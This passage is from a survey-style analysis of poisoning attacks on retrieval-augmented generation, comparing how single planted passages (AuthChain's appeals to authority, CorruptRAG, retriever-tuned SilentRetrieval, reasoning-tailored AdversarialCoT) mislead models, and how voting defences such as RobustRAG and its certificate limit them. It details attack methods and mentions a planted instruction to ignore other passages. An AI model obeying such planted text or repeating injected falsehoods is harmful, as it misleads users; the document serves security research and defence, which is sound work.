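In every test, the attack matched the best of its four rivals or beat it by up to 11 percentage points. That lead is hard to trust because the paper's results for the attack vary by more. In the main test with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the attack succeeded on 88% of questions in Natural Questions and on 80% and 62% in the other two datasets. In a later test with the same model, retriever and default settings, the rates were 71%, 70% and 56%. The 17-point gap on Natural Questions is unlikely to be due to chance, and the paper doesn't explain it.

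### Citing authorities

AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance*, starts from only the question and the target answer. Its planted passage covers every part of the question, so that it seems more complete than the genuine passages, and attributes the false answer to a respected institution. The passage doesn't need to dispute the correct answer.

The researchers tested it on six models, using the full corpora and the same 100 questions per dataset as Zou and colleagues. Measured by substring matching, the attack's average success rate was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. A plain false claim succeeded on average 59.5%, 44.8% and 56.2% of the time on the same questions. The attack was about as effective on large models as on small ones, succeeding 81% of the time on Natural Questions against both GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

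AuthChain's passages don't copy the question's wording, as the plain attack's do, which seems to make them less sensitive to how users phrase the question. When the researchers reworded the questions, AuthChain's success rate never fell by more than six points and sometimes rose.

Earlier conversation reduced it much more. The researchers had a language model write three rounds of related dialogue to precede each target question and then tested GPT-3.5.

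| Dataset | AuthChain, question alone | AuthChain, after dialogue | Plain claim, question alone | Plain claim, after dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90% | 61% | 69% | 27% |
| MS-MARCO | 74% | 54% | 47% | 16% |
| Natural Questions | 74% | 57% | 54% | 24% |

The researchers suspect that the dialogue contained evidence for the correct answer. If so, it acted like extra genuine text that the attacker could not displace. Nearly all the other results come from isolated questions, so they may overstate the effect of a single planted passage when the user has already been discussing the subject.

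### Attackers with more access

The attacks above need no access to the system. Two others do, and both use it to improve a single passage.

Qian's attack, SilentRetrieval, requires access to the retriever's parameters. It tunes a passage to the retriever while trying to keep the text fluent, because earlier attacks of this type often produced gibberish that a filter or a human reader would detect. With Llama 2 7B and the GPT-4 judge described earlier, Qian measured 57.5% success on Natural Questions, using the 361,000-passage corpus, and 54.8% on the full MS-MARCO corpus. The tests covered 3,452 and 6,980 questions respectively, so sampling error is small.

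Success rates were lower than in most of the other papers, but Qian was also trying to make the passages look ordinary. Ten annotators rated 150 passages of each kind. Based on average ratings, they found 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's passages suspicious, compared with 56.7% of those from Qian's version of the *PoisonedRAG* attack and 7.3% of genuine ones. The attack is weaker if the attacker can tune passages only to a different retriever from the one in use, with an average success rate of 39.3% over five other retrievers.

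The 57.5% may overstate the false claim's effect. When Qian planted the tuned passage without the claim, the judge still counted 21.3% of replies as endorsing the target answer. In most other tests, passages that make no false claim succeed only 1% to 10% of the time. Qian calls the successes without the claim incidental but doesn't explain why there are so many.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdversarialCoT*, target reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their attacker can put the target question to the system and see the retrieved passages, the model's reasoning and its answer. A second language model then revises the planted passage, for up to three rounds, so that its argument resembles the target model's reasoning and addresses objections that appear there. The budget is one passage, but the attacker has to be able to replace it after seeing how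 it performed, which requires considerably more access than a single Wikipedia edit would give.

The researchers used k = 5 and checked the final answers by hand. The attack succeeded 66% to 75% of the time with DeepSeek-R1, 71% to 80% with Alibaba's Qwen3 and 52% to 71% with GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The paper gives 59% for GLM-4.5 on MS-MARCO, but its retrieval and persuasion rates for that test multiply to 52%, so 59% is probably a misprint.

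Reasoning gave some protection against simpler attacks. Song and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. A planted instruction to ignore the other passages succeeded on 65% of questions with the ordinary model and 32% with the reasoning model. For a plain false claim, the rates were 58% and 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. The tailored attack succeeded on 72% and 74%, so reasoning did not lower its success rate.

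Much of the tailoring is specific to one model. When the researchers used passages written for one reasoning model to attack another, success fell in 15 of 18 cases. On Natural Questions it fell every time, by 19% to 65%. An attacker who doesn't know which model a system uses would therefore succeed less often than the main results suggest.

### Which results can be compared

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) plants ten passages per question, so it isn't a single-passage attack, though it is sometimes grouped with them. Each passage mixes a false claim with harmless text to get past filters. In the paper's tests, planted passages could make up at least half of the context, so the attack may succeed by outnumbering the genuine evidence. The paper also tests CorruptRAG with a single passage, but its main results are all for systems with a defence switched on.

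The table lists each attack's results from the paper that introduced it, plus the plain baseline. Ranges cover the models tested. Every test used a context of five passages.

| Attack | What the attacker has | Corpus | Scoring | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false claim, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | Question | Full | Judge | 52–69% | 60–83% | 55–69% |
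| CorruptRAG, same paper | Question, correct answer | Full | Judge | 85–97% | 84–98% | 85–96% |
| AuthChain, from *One Shot Dominance* | Question | Full | Substring | 74–81% | 85–90% | 74–85% |
| *DenialRAG* | Question, correct answer | Size not given | Substring | 44–89% | 44–94% | 31–86% |
| *ToxicRAG* | Question | 115 to 9,139 passages | Judge | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |
| SilentRetrieval, from Qian | Question, retriever's parameters | 361,000 (Natural Questions), full (MS-MARCO) | Judge | 57.5% | Not tested | 54.8% |
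| AdversarialCoT, from Song and colleagues | Question, repeated access to the system | Size not given | By hand | 52–74% | 71–80% | 52–71% |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable, because they come from the same paper and use the same models, corpora and judge. Judging criteria also differ between rows. CorruptRAG counted a reply as a success if it contained the target answer in some form, while Qian's judge required the reply to endorse that answer. SilentRetrieval's success rate on Natural Questions would be 68.9% by substring matching, rather than 57.5%.

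The *ToxicRAG* row is the least comparable with the others because its corpora were tiny. Its 86% to 91% on Natural Questions doesn't show that the attack beats AuthChain, which faced 2.7 million genuine passages. SilentRetrieval did better than the plain false claim under its own strict scoring, although its results look weak beside those of the other attacks. Qian's one-passage rerun of *PoisonedRAG* succeeded on 48.2% of Natural Questions targets and 44.7% on MS-MARCO. Joint-GCG, which tunes passages to both the retriever and the language model, did better than SilentRetrieval, at 62.8% and 58.3%, but its text was less fluent.

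Reruns of an attack may not be faithful either. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so unnatural writing scores high. The *PoisonedRAG* passages for Natural Questions had an average GPT-2 perplexity of 73.8 in *One Shot Dominance* and 412.6 in Qian's paper. The difference is so large that the two papers are unlikely to have run the same attack, even though both use the same name for it.

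Original results and reruns also differ widely for the newer attacks. These are the rates for GPT-4o in the paper that introduced each attack and in *DenialRAG*.

| Attack and dataset | Original paper | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| AuthChain, Natural Questions | 81% | 51% |
| AuthChain, HotpotQA | 88% | 67% |
| AuthChain, MS-MARCO | 84% | 38% |
| CorruptRAG, Natural Questions | 85% | 44% |
| CorruptRAG, HotpotQA | 89% | 57% |
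| CorruptRAG, MS-MARCO | 88% | 36% |

Differences in scoring can't explain AuthChain's losses, because both papers used substring matching. The rerun used only questions that the system had answered correctly, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Researchers also tend to put more effort into their own attack than into the ones they compare it with, so the original figures may be closer to a careful attacker's results and the reruns closer to a careless one's.

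In all of these comparisons, an attack designed for a single passage usually beats a plain false claim. The ranking of the newer attacks varies more between papers. AuthChain did better than CorruptRAG in *ToxicRAG*'s tests on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but worse on average in *DenialRAG*'s. The choice of models may explain the difference, because *ToxicRAG* tested only small models, and AuthChain also beat CorruptRAG on Natural Questions with the two smallest models in *DenialRAG*'s tests.

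### Failures of retrieval and failures of persuasion

Dividing the attack's overall success rate by the retrieval rate gives a rough estimate of how often the model gives the attacker's answer once the planted passage is retrieved. This estimate ignores how often the model would give that answer without the planted passage.

| Attack, model and dataset | Retrieved | Overall success | Success once retrieved |
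|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false claim, GPT-4o mini, Natural Questions | 99% | 69% | 70% |
| CorruptRAG, GPT-4o mini, Natural Questions | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| AuthChain, six-model average, Natural Questions | 94% | 78% | 83% |
| SilentRetrieval, Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 77% | 57.5% | 75% |
| AdversarialCoT, DeepSeek-R1, Natural Questions | 99% | 66% | 67% |
| *ToxicRAG*, Llama 3 8B, MS-MARCO | 66% | 62% | 94% |

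The plain false claim failed almost entirely because it didn't persuade the model. *ToxicRAG*'s attack on MS-MARCO failed mostly because its passages weren't retrieved. No planted passage reached the context for 34 of the 100 questions, which accounts for nearly all of the attack's 38 failures. The retrieval rate also counts passages planted for other questions, so the passages planted for the question being asked may have been retrieved less often. In the same paper, a plain false claim reached the context for 88% of questions but succeeded on only 37%. Both attacks were tested on a corpus of about 9,000 passages, and the full MS-MARCO corpus has nearly a thousand times as many. The more persuasive passage would probably lose more of its success there, because it was already retrieved less often.

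AuthChain's two parts show how an attack can improve in one respect and get worse in another. The researchers planted each part alone and measured its success on the same six models. These are the averages for Natural Questions.

| Planted text | Retrieved | Overall success | Success once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part that covers the whole question | 93% | 62% | 66% |
| Part that cites an authority | 65% | 55% | 85% |
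| Both | 94% | 78% | 83% |

The appeal to authority persuaded the models more often, but the retriever missed it for about a third of questions. The retriever found the part that covered the question almost every time, though that part persuaded the models less often. Combining them kept most of the benefit of each. The comparison is imperfect because the questions for which the retriever found the appeal to authority may also have been easier to attack.

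Song and colleagues' revisions mostly made the passages more persuasive. With DeepSeek-R1 on Natural Questions, the revisions raised the retrieval rate from 91% to 99% and the success rate of retrieved passages from 31% to 67%. Better retrieval alone would have raised overall success from 28% to about 30%, and better persuasion alone to about 61%. Seeing the model's reasoning therefore helped the attacker much more than seeing the search results.

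Rewording a question can make a planted passage less likely to be retrieved and less likely to change the answer once retrieved. On MS-MARCO, rewording lowered the retrieval rate of CorruptRAG's fixed-pattern passages from 95% to 82% and the attack's overall success rate from 92% to 74%. Most of that drop came from retrieval, but the success rate once retrieved also fell, from about 97% to 90%.

A planted passage can also fail to persuade the model when it contradicts something the model already knows. Qian found that SilentRetrieval often failed on well-established constants such as the speed of light, where Llama 2 answered with the value it had learned in training. These cases made up about 18% of the attack's failures. If the model never learned a fact, such as a detail in a company's internal documents, only the other retrieved passages could contradict the planted one.

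## Whether planted passages must outnumber the genuine evidence

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which introduced CorruptRAG, claims that earlier attacks work only when planted passages outnumber the retrieved passages that give the correct answer. If that were right, the poison budget for a question would depend on how many correct passages the system retrieves for it, and an attacker with one passage could rarely succeed without a special technique like CorruptRAG's.

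The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. Planted passages that simply state a false answer often succeed when they are a minority of the passages in the context, but they rarely succeed when several other passages clearly state the correct answer. Planted passages that dispute the correct answer often succeed even then.

### Contexts with one to five planted passages

Zou and colleagues ran the most direct test. They fixed the context at five passages and varied how many were planted, choosing the planted ones at random from those written for the question. The attacker knew nothing about the retriever.

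| Planted passages out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted passage succeeded about half the time alongside four genuine ones, and two succeeded on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of questions. The researchers report very high success once more than three of the five passages are planted. They suspect that attacks with fewer planted passages sometimes fail because the model can still answer from the genuine ones. This explanation is probably right, but the table shows no sudden jump in success when planted passages become the majority.

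Two simple models, neither from the paper, make this easier to judge. Their predictions below are just arithmetic based on the paper's one-passage results.

The first is a majority rule, in which the model gives whichever answer more passages support. If every genuine passage supports the correct answer, the attack should almost always fail with one or two planted passages and almost always succeed with three or more.

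In the second model, each planted passage has the same independent chance p of producing the target answer, and one success is enough. With m planted passages, the success rate is

1 − (1 − p)^m

On Natural Questions, the chance p that a single planted passage succeeds is 0.48. Two planted passages both fail with probability 0.52 × 0.52, or 0.27, so the predicted success rate is 73%. Each pair in the table gives the predicted rate and then the measured one. The two rates match in the first row because p was set to the rate measured there.

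| Planted passages | Majority rule | Independent chances, Natural Questions | Independent chances, HotpotQA | Independent chances, MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near 0% | 48% / 48% | 54% / 54% | 44% / 44% |
| 2 | Near 0% | 73% / 76% | 79% / 64% | 69% / 65% |
| 3 | Near 100% | 86% / 84% | 90% / 78% | 82% / 84% |
| 4 | Near 100% | 93% / 90% | 96% / 88% | 90% / 93% |
| 5 | Near 100% | 96% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 94% / 99% |

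The majority rule fits the results poorly on all three datasets. Assuming independent chances gives predictions within about five points of the results on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, which is well within sampling error for 100 questions. On HotpotQA, the same assumption gives predictions that are 15 points too high for two planted passages and 12 points too high for three.

One possible reason is that some questions are easier to attack than others. If a planted passage had a 90% chance of success on half the questions and an 18% chance on the rest, one passage would succeed on 54% of questions overall. A second would raise that only to 66%, close to the measured 64%, because it would mostly succeed on questions where the first already had. But the small gain may instead be specific to that set of passages. When the attacker tuned the passages to the retriever, the HotpotQA rates were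 51%, 75%, 91%, 93% and 94%, all within about three points of what independent chances predict.

A good fit doesn't prove that the model works this way. Each planted passage also replaces a genuine one, so the test can't separate the effect of adding false claims from that of removing genuine evidence. The success rates for mixed contexts may be too high, because substring matching is less reliable when genuine evidence is present. If the matching inflated the rates for one and two planted passages, the true rates would rise more steeply as planted passages approach a majority.

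### How much correct evidence a context contains

The majority rule above assumes that every genuine passage supports the correct answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* makes a narrower claim that counts only the passages that give the correct answer, which are usually few. In the paper's check of 50 Natural Questions queries, most had fewer than three such passages in the top five, and only a few had four.

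Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) report an even lower count in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. For most of their Natural Questions targets, only one of the top five passages contained the correct answer. The two papers share several authors, so the counts are not fully independent. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that most questions had at most five relevant genuine passages in the entire corpus.

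Planted passages can therefore outnumber the passages that support the correct answer while still being a minority of those retrieved. If only one of the five passages names the correct answer, two planted passages outnumber it, even though three of the five are genuine. A single planted passage ties with it.

Counting only the passages that answer the question makes the majority rule much harder to reject. Suppose, using invented shares that roughly match the published counts, that 20% of questions have no correct passage in the context, 55% have one, 15% have two and 10% have three. Suppose also that the attack wins half of all ties, and ignore any correct passages that the planted ones push out. The majority rule then predicts success rates of about 48%, 83% and 95% for one, two and three planted passages, and 100% for four or five. The measured rates on Natural Questions were 48%, 76%,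 84%, 90% and 100%. The rule overestimates the rates for two, three and four planted passages, but it no longer predicts a jump at three. Zou and colleagues' test therefore rules out a simple vote among all five passages, but not a vote among those that answer the question.

The same point applies to their HotpotQA test with 50 retrieved passages, five of them planted. If HotpotQA questions also have at most five relevant genuine passages, the planted passages may have matched or outnumbered the correct evidence even though they were only a tenth of the passages retrieved.

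Results from attacks that plant one passage are harder to reconcile with the claim, because one passage can outnumber the correct evidence only when the context has none. In the CorruptRAG paper's baseline, one plain false claim succeeded on 69% of Natural Questions targets with GPT-4o mini. If most questions have exactly one correct passage in the top five, fewer than half can have none, so some of the successes must have come from questions where correct evidence was available. This reasoning is approximate, since the correct passages were counted on a different set of questions from those attacked, and the planted passage may sometimes have pushed the only correct one out of the context.

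Having to outnumber the genuine evidence may make little practical difference to an attacker. If the context has only one correct passage, the attacker needs two planted ones to outnumber it. That is just above the minimum of one and well below the five that Zou and colleagues used.

### Adding correct passages

Adding correct evidence and checking whether the attack still works is a better test of the claim. In the CorruptRAG experiment described earlier, adding five correct passages per question cut the success rate of a plain false claim on Natural Questions to 14%, but CorruptRAG's fixed-pattern passage still succeeded 80% of the time.

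These drops must mean that the model became much less likely to repeat the false claim once it had read several passages that contradicted it. Worse retrieval can't explain them. Five new passages can push a planted one down by at most five places, and the researchers also raised the retrieval depth from five to ten, so any planted passage that was in the context before is still there.

CorruptRAG's results are the strongest evidence that a planted passage can override genuine evidence. The version that a language model rewrites as natural prose did about as well as the fixed-pattern one. When opposing passages were added, its success fell from 95% to 81% on Natural Questions, from 97% to 74% on HotpotQA and from 96% to 77% on MS-MARCO. The paper doesn't report how many of the added passages reached the context. Most probably did, since they were written for these questions, and the planted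 passage would then have been outnumbered by about five to one.

Zhang and colleagues also added correct passages, but kept the retrieval depth at five. They made a medium and a large expansion of each dataset and used only questions for which the unattacked system did not give the target answer. Their retrieval scores imply that they planted five passages per question, even for CorruptRAG. The table compares plain false claims with the natural-prose version of CorruptRAG, using GPT-4o mini. The average number of planted passages in the context is calculated from the retrieval scores.

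| Dataset | Plain: planted passages in context | Plain: ASR | CorruptRAG: planted passages in context | CorruptRAG: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, original | 4.8 | 62% | 4.8 | 88% |
| Natural Questions, medium | 2.4 | 11% | 2.0 | 50% |
| Natural Questions, large | 1.0 | 3% | 0.9 | 20% |
| HotpotQA, original | 5.0 | 81% | 5.0 | 99% |
| HotpotQA, medium | 2.5 | 20% | 1.8 | 47% |
| HotpotQA, large | 0.9 | 5% | 0.7 | 12% |
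| MS-MARCO, original | 4.7 | 81% | 4.8 | 96% |
| MS-MARCO, medium | 2.9 | 30% | 3.5 | 66% |
| MS-MARCO, large | 1.4 | 8% | 2.4 | 44% |

In the medium version of Natural Questions, planted passages filled nearly half of the context, yet plain false claims succeeded only 11% of the time. In Zou and colleagues' fixed contexts, two planted passages out of five succeeded 76% of the time. The obvious difference is that most of the other passages probably stated the correct answer in the expanded dataset, while most did not in the original. The two tests also used different models and scoring rules, and the plain attack was weaker in Zhang and colleagues' setup from the start, at 62% compared with 97%. But those differences are unlikely to explain a 65-point gap.

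The extra passages reduced success by displacing some planted passages and making the model more likely to reject those that remained. The averages can't fully separate these effects. An average of 2.0 planted passages could mean two in every context, or three in two-thirds of contexts and none in the rest. CorruptRAG's 50% success rate in the medium version of Natural Questions therefore doesn't prove that its passages succeeded while outnumbered. The one-passage test above is stronger evidence on that point.

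Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied retrieval depth. On the original Natural Questions, most attacks stayed highly effective at every depth tested, because the additional passages were mostly irrelevant. On the expanded versions, deeper retrieval brought in more planted passages but also correct ones, so most attacks did not become more successful. CorruptRAG, however, became more effective with depth on the medium version.

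### Two or three correct documents for each false one

*One Shot Dominance* varied the proportion of correct evidence. The researchers sampled 600 HotpotQA questions and kept 118 that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval. They made false documents by replacing the correct answer in authentic documents with a wrong one. They then made a second version using AuthChain, their one-passage attack, which added appeals to authority. They mixed each kind of false document with authentic ones so that correct documents made up half, two-thirds or three-quarters of the total.

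| Model and type of false document | Half correct | Two-thirds correct | Three-quarters correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain | 37.6% | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5, with authority | 71.7% | 52.1% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4, plain | 41.1% | 16.2% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4, with authority | 55.4% | 40.2% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17.9% | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o, with authority | 55.5% | 43.5% | 46.1% |

Plain falsehoods did badly even when they made up half of the documents, and with GPT-4o they almost never succeeded when correct documents outnumbered them three to one. At that ratio, falsehoods backed by an authority still succeeded more than 40% of the time with all three models.

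The success rate of the authority-backed attacks also stopped falling as the share of correct documents grew. Averaged over the three models, it was 61% when half of the documents were correct and 45% at both two-thirds and three-quarters. If the answers depended on the number of documents on each side, the rate should have fallen again at three-quarters. Additional correct documents may stop helping once a model treats the authority-backed one as more reliable, though the test doesn't show how the models reached their answers.

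This test was hard on the attacker in one respect, because GPT-3.5 could already answer all the questions correctly from its training, which therefore supported the correct documents. The researchers expected its successors to be able to answer them too. In Zou and colleagues' test, however, the system got 30% of the Natural Questions targets wrong even without an attack.

The plain documents were also unusually weak. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reviews earlier work on how models handle text that contradicts their training. In one set of experiments, researchers replaced the correct answer in a passage with a wrong one, and seven models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. When other researchers wrote fluent false passages from scratch and showed a model only those, it adopted the false answer about 96% of the time. A swapped answer may look implausible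 because the passage still contains details that fit the original answer. The gap between the plain and authority-backed documents may therefore partly reflect how badly the plain ones were made.

### Planted majorities that fail

The same paper also reports the reverse test, with false documents in the majority. The researchers collected 323 documents that supported correct answers and mixed them with false documents written by GPT-4. When half of the documents were false, GPT-4o's replies contained the correct answer 86.7% of the time. When three-quarters were false, the figure was still 79.7%. GPT-4's rate fell from 86.4% to 78.1%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 65.7% to 60.7%.

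Outnumbering the correct evidence three to one therefore wasn't enough to make these models stop using it. The models may have learned some of the answers in training, and the scoring rule gave credit to any reply that contained the correct answer, even if it also gave the false one. But if the models had simply followed the majority of passages, their scores would have dropped by far more than seven or eight points.

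The researchers also rewrote the correct documents with the part of AuthChain that covers every element of a question. When three-quarters of the documents were false, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.7% to 88.2%. The technique can therefore make true passages more persuasive as well as false ones, but an operator would need to know which documents were true before rewriting them.

### Why some passages count for more

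These results make more sense if models give some passages much more weight than others. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) tested which features of a text make it convincing to models when sources conflict. Changing the style in ways that tend to influence people often had no effect or made the text less convincing. Making the text more relevant to the question, with little change to its style, made it substantially more convincing.

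Planted passages have an advantage because the attacker writes them for one question. Zou and colleagues suspect that the text added to match the question and get the passage retrieved also helps persuade the model. Their tests with fixed contexts give this some support. When they tuned that text to the retriever, which can turn it into near-gibberish, a single planted passage succeeded less often on all three datasets (40%, 51% and 35%, compared with 48%, 54% and 44% without tuning). Each difference is small enough to be chance, and the pattern didn't hold consistently with more planted passages.

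Relevance may also explain part of AuthChain's success. AuthChain uses the elements of the question when it writes its appeals to authority, so the new text is probably more relevant. Its results therefore may not conflict with the finding that style matters little, even though an appeal to authority looks like a matter of style. *One Shot Dominance* doesn't test an appeal to authority that leaves relevance unchanged.

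*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes another experiment, in which a model followed a false document when it was the only one shown, but resisted a contradicting document after seeing evidence for its original answer. This fits with the finding that plain attacks succeed far less often when researchers add correct passages. It also shows why results from contexts with no genuine evidence are a poor guide to contexts that have some.

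### Why one passage being sufficient is not overriding

Dahal and Xiong found that one planted passage was sufficient in all 96 successful five-passage attacks on HotpotQA, but this doesn't show that one falsehood can override the genuine evidence.

The contexts in those attacks contained only planted passages, and the researchers checked each one by showing it to the model with no other passages. The planted passages therefore had no genuine evidence to override.

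The result does show that a planted passage could convince a model without support from the other four. The test is essentially a check of the generation condition. A very high rate is unsurprising because models adopt a fluent false passage about 96% of the time when it is the only source, especially since a question passed if any one of its five passages worked.

The researchers ran the same check in other settings:

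| Model and dataset | Planted passages | Retrieval depth | One passage was sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 1 | 5 | 57 of 60 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 5 | 5 | 96 of 96 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 1 | 10 | 55 of 59 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 5 | 10 | 77 of 78 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 1 | 5 | 60 of 64 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 5 | 5 | 91 of 92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, HotpotQA | 1 | 5 | 54 of 57 |
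| Llama 3.1 70B, HotpotQA | 5 | 5 | 95 of 95 |

The first row is slightly puzzling. If the check had kept the genuine passages, a context with one planted passage would usually have been the same as in the original attack, and the result should have been close to 60 of 60. The three exceptions suggest that the check also removed the genuine passages. In those cases, the genuine text may have produced the target answer, since 14 of the 60 replies contained it before the attack.

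The original one-passage attack is better evidence of whether a planted passage can override genuine ones, because genuine passages filled most of each context. The attack succeeded on 10 of the 21 HotpotQA questions whose contexts held all the supporting passages. HotpotQA normally lists two supporting passages per question, so they probably outnumbered the planted passage two to one.

Even this result has problems. HotpotQA spreads its evidence across articles, so each of the two genuine passages may supply only part of the correct answer, while the planted one states a complete false answer. The count of 10 successes also comes from substring matching, and the judge's count across all 100 questions was lower. If the same proportion held for these 21 questions, about six of the 10 successes would be real. Those six would still show one planted passage overriding two genuine ones, but they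 are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### When genuine passages help the attacker

All the tests above treat genuine passages as either irrelevant or opposed to the planted one. A genuine passage can also supply part of the reasoning behind the false answer. Suppose a question asks where the director of a film was born. A genuine passage names the director, and a planted passage gives a false birthplace for that person without mentioning the film. Neither passage answers the question alone, but together they lead to the attacker's answer.

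Dahal and Xiong tested this kind of attack, which they call split knowledge, on 311 HotpotQA questions. They counted an attack as a strict success only if the target answer appeared when the context contained both the planted passage and the matching genuine one, and disappeared when they removed either or both. They left the other retrieved passages in place throughout.

| Retriever and model | Target appeared without attack | Target appeared with attack | One planted passage was sufficient | Strict successes |
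|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Llama 3 8B | 10 | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| BGE, Llama 3 8B | 8 | 18 | 12 | 2 |
| Contriever, Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 18 | 14 | 0 |

The attack worked poorly. In the first setup, the target answer appeared for 27 of 311 questions, and only seven of those cases clearly depended on combining the two passages. Retrieval was part of the problem, since both passages reached the context for only 149 questions, but seven is still less than 5% of those. The larger model had no cases that clearly depended on combining the passages, although the ordinary one-passage attack worked on it almost as well as on the smaller model.

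In 17 of the 27 cases, the planted passage produced the target answer on its own, so it had not depended on the genuine one. An attack can succeed by combining planted and genuine passages, but this probably explains very few of the successes in the ordinary tests. With one planted passage per question and a depth of five, Dahal and Xiong found only one newly induced success on HotpotQA that required both planted and genuine text, and none on Natural Questions.

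## How voting and filtering defences change the number needed

In an undefended system, one persuasive planted passage can override several genuine ones. A voting defence gives each passage at most one vote, so the attacker has to outnumber the genuine passages, however persuasive the planted text is. Filtering defences try to remove planted passages or make the system refuse to answer. Most of them look for signs that appear only with certain numbers of planted passages, so the number that defeats one defence may be the number that another detects most easily.

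### One vote per passage

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, designed a voting defence called RobustRAG, which they presented at the IEEE's SaTML security conference in 2026. It works in four steps:

1. The system gives each retrieved passage to the model separately, along with the question. The model answers from that passage or says it doesn't know.
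2. The system discards the "don't know" replies and extracts keywords from the rest. It counts a keyword only once per reply, so repeating a name many times in one passage gains the attacker nothing.
3. It keeps the keywords that appear in enough replies.
4. It gives the model the question and the surviving keywords, without the passages, and the model writes the final answer.

The system counts keywords because replies that support the same answer, such as "Sauron" and "The villain is Sauron", rarely match word for word. For longer answers, Xiang and colleagues also built a version in which the model reads each passage separately and the system adds up the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Each probability is at most 1, which also limits how much one passage can contribute.

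Suppose a system retrieves five passages for the question about the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings*, answers from each one separately, and takes a plurality vote. The top two passages name Sauron. The other three don't name the villain, so the model answers "I don't know" for each. Each planted passage names Gollum and pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine passage.

| Planted passages | Votes for Sauron | Votes for Gollum | Answer |
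|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | Sauron |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Sauron |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Gollum |

With the vote, the attacker needs three planted passages to outnumber the two genuine ones, where one might have been enough without it. In general, if g genuine passages in the context give the correct answer, the attacker needs g + 1. On Natural Questions, g is often 1, so the attacker often needs only two.

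The attacker may also need fewer planted passages if they push out correct ones. If the second Sauron passage had ranked fifth, the first planted passage would have pushed it out, and two planted passages would have won by two votes to one.

Reading passages separately also means that the model sees each planted passage with no genuine text to contradict it. Models nearly always answer with a fluent falsehood when it is their only source, so the attacker can expect almost one vote per planted passage retrieved.

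RobustRAG's actual rule is more lenient than a plurality vote. For short answers, a keyword survives if its count is at least

min(0.2 × n, 3)

where n is the number of replies that gave an answer. With one planted passage and two that name Sauron, n is 3 and the threshold is 0.6, so "Gollum" survives with a single vote. The model then sees both names, without their counts, and has to choose. A keyword with one vote is eliminated only when n is at least 6, which can't happen with five passages. Xiang and colleagues chose these settings for a system that retrieves ten. An operator who retrieves five would need a higher threshold, at the risk of eliminating correct keywords as well.

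### What the certificate guarantees

Testing a defence against known attacks doesn't show how it would do against a stronger attack. Xiang and colleagues therefore provide a certificate, which is a proof that the answer to a particular question will meet a minimum quality. The proof holds whatever the attacker writes in up to k′ of the k retrieved passages, wherever those passages rank, and even if the attacker knows every detail of the system.

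The proof is easiest to follow for a plurality vote. An attacker who inserts k′ passages pushes out the k′ lowest-ranked genuine ones, so the top k − k′ remain. If the leading answer among those passages is ahead by more than k′ votes, the attacker can't overturn it. In the example above, Sauron leads by two votes, so the answer is certified against one planted passage but not two.

The proof for keywords sorts them by how many votes they have from the remaining genuine passages. Some will survive whatever the attacker does, and some can't survive even with every planted vote. The attacker can affect only whether the rest survive. The procedure tries every combination of these remaining keywords, generates the final answer for each combination and records the worst. If there are more than 15 such keywords, it certifies nothing.

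Xiang and colleagues tested this with ten passages from Google Search, one of which was corrupted. The ranges below cover two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Llama 2, and both versions of the defence.

| Questions | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Natural Questions | 53–62% | 26–36% |

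A certified accuracy of 38% means that 38% of answers are proven to stay correct when any one passage is corrupted. The other 62% lack that guarantee, but attacks on them may still fail. In tests with one planted *PoisonedRAG* passage, the attack succeeded on 3% to 15% of the RealtimeQA short-answer questions with the defence, compared with 76% to 80% without it.

Certified accuracy falls as more passages are corrupted, and reaches zero when five of the ten are corrupted. The guarantee depends on how many planted passages reach the context, not how many are in the corpus. If an attacker plants five passages, a certificate for one corrupted passage still holds when the retriever finds only one of them, but not when it finds two.

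For short answers, the certificate relies on substring matching, so a reply that names both Sauron and Gollum would pass.

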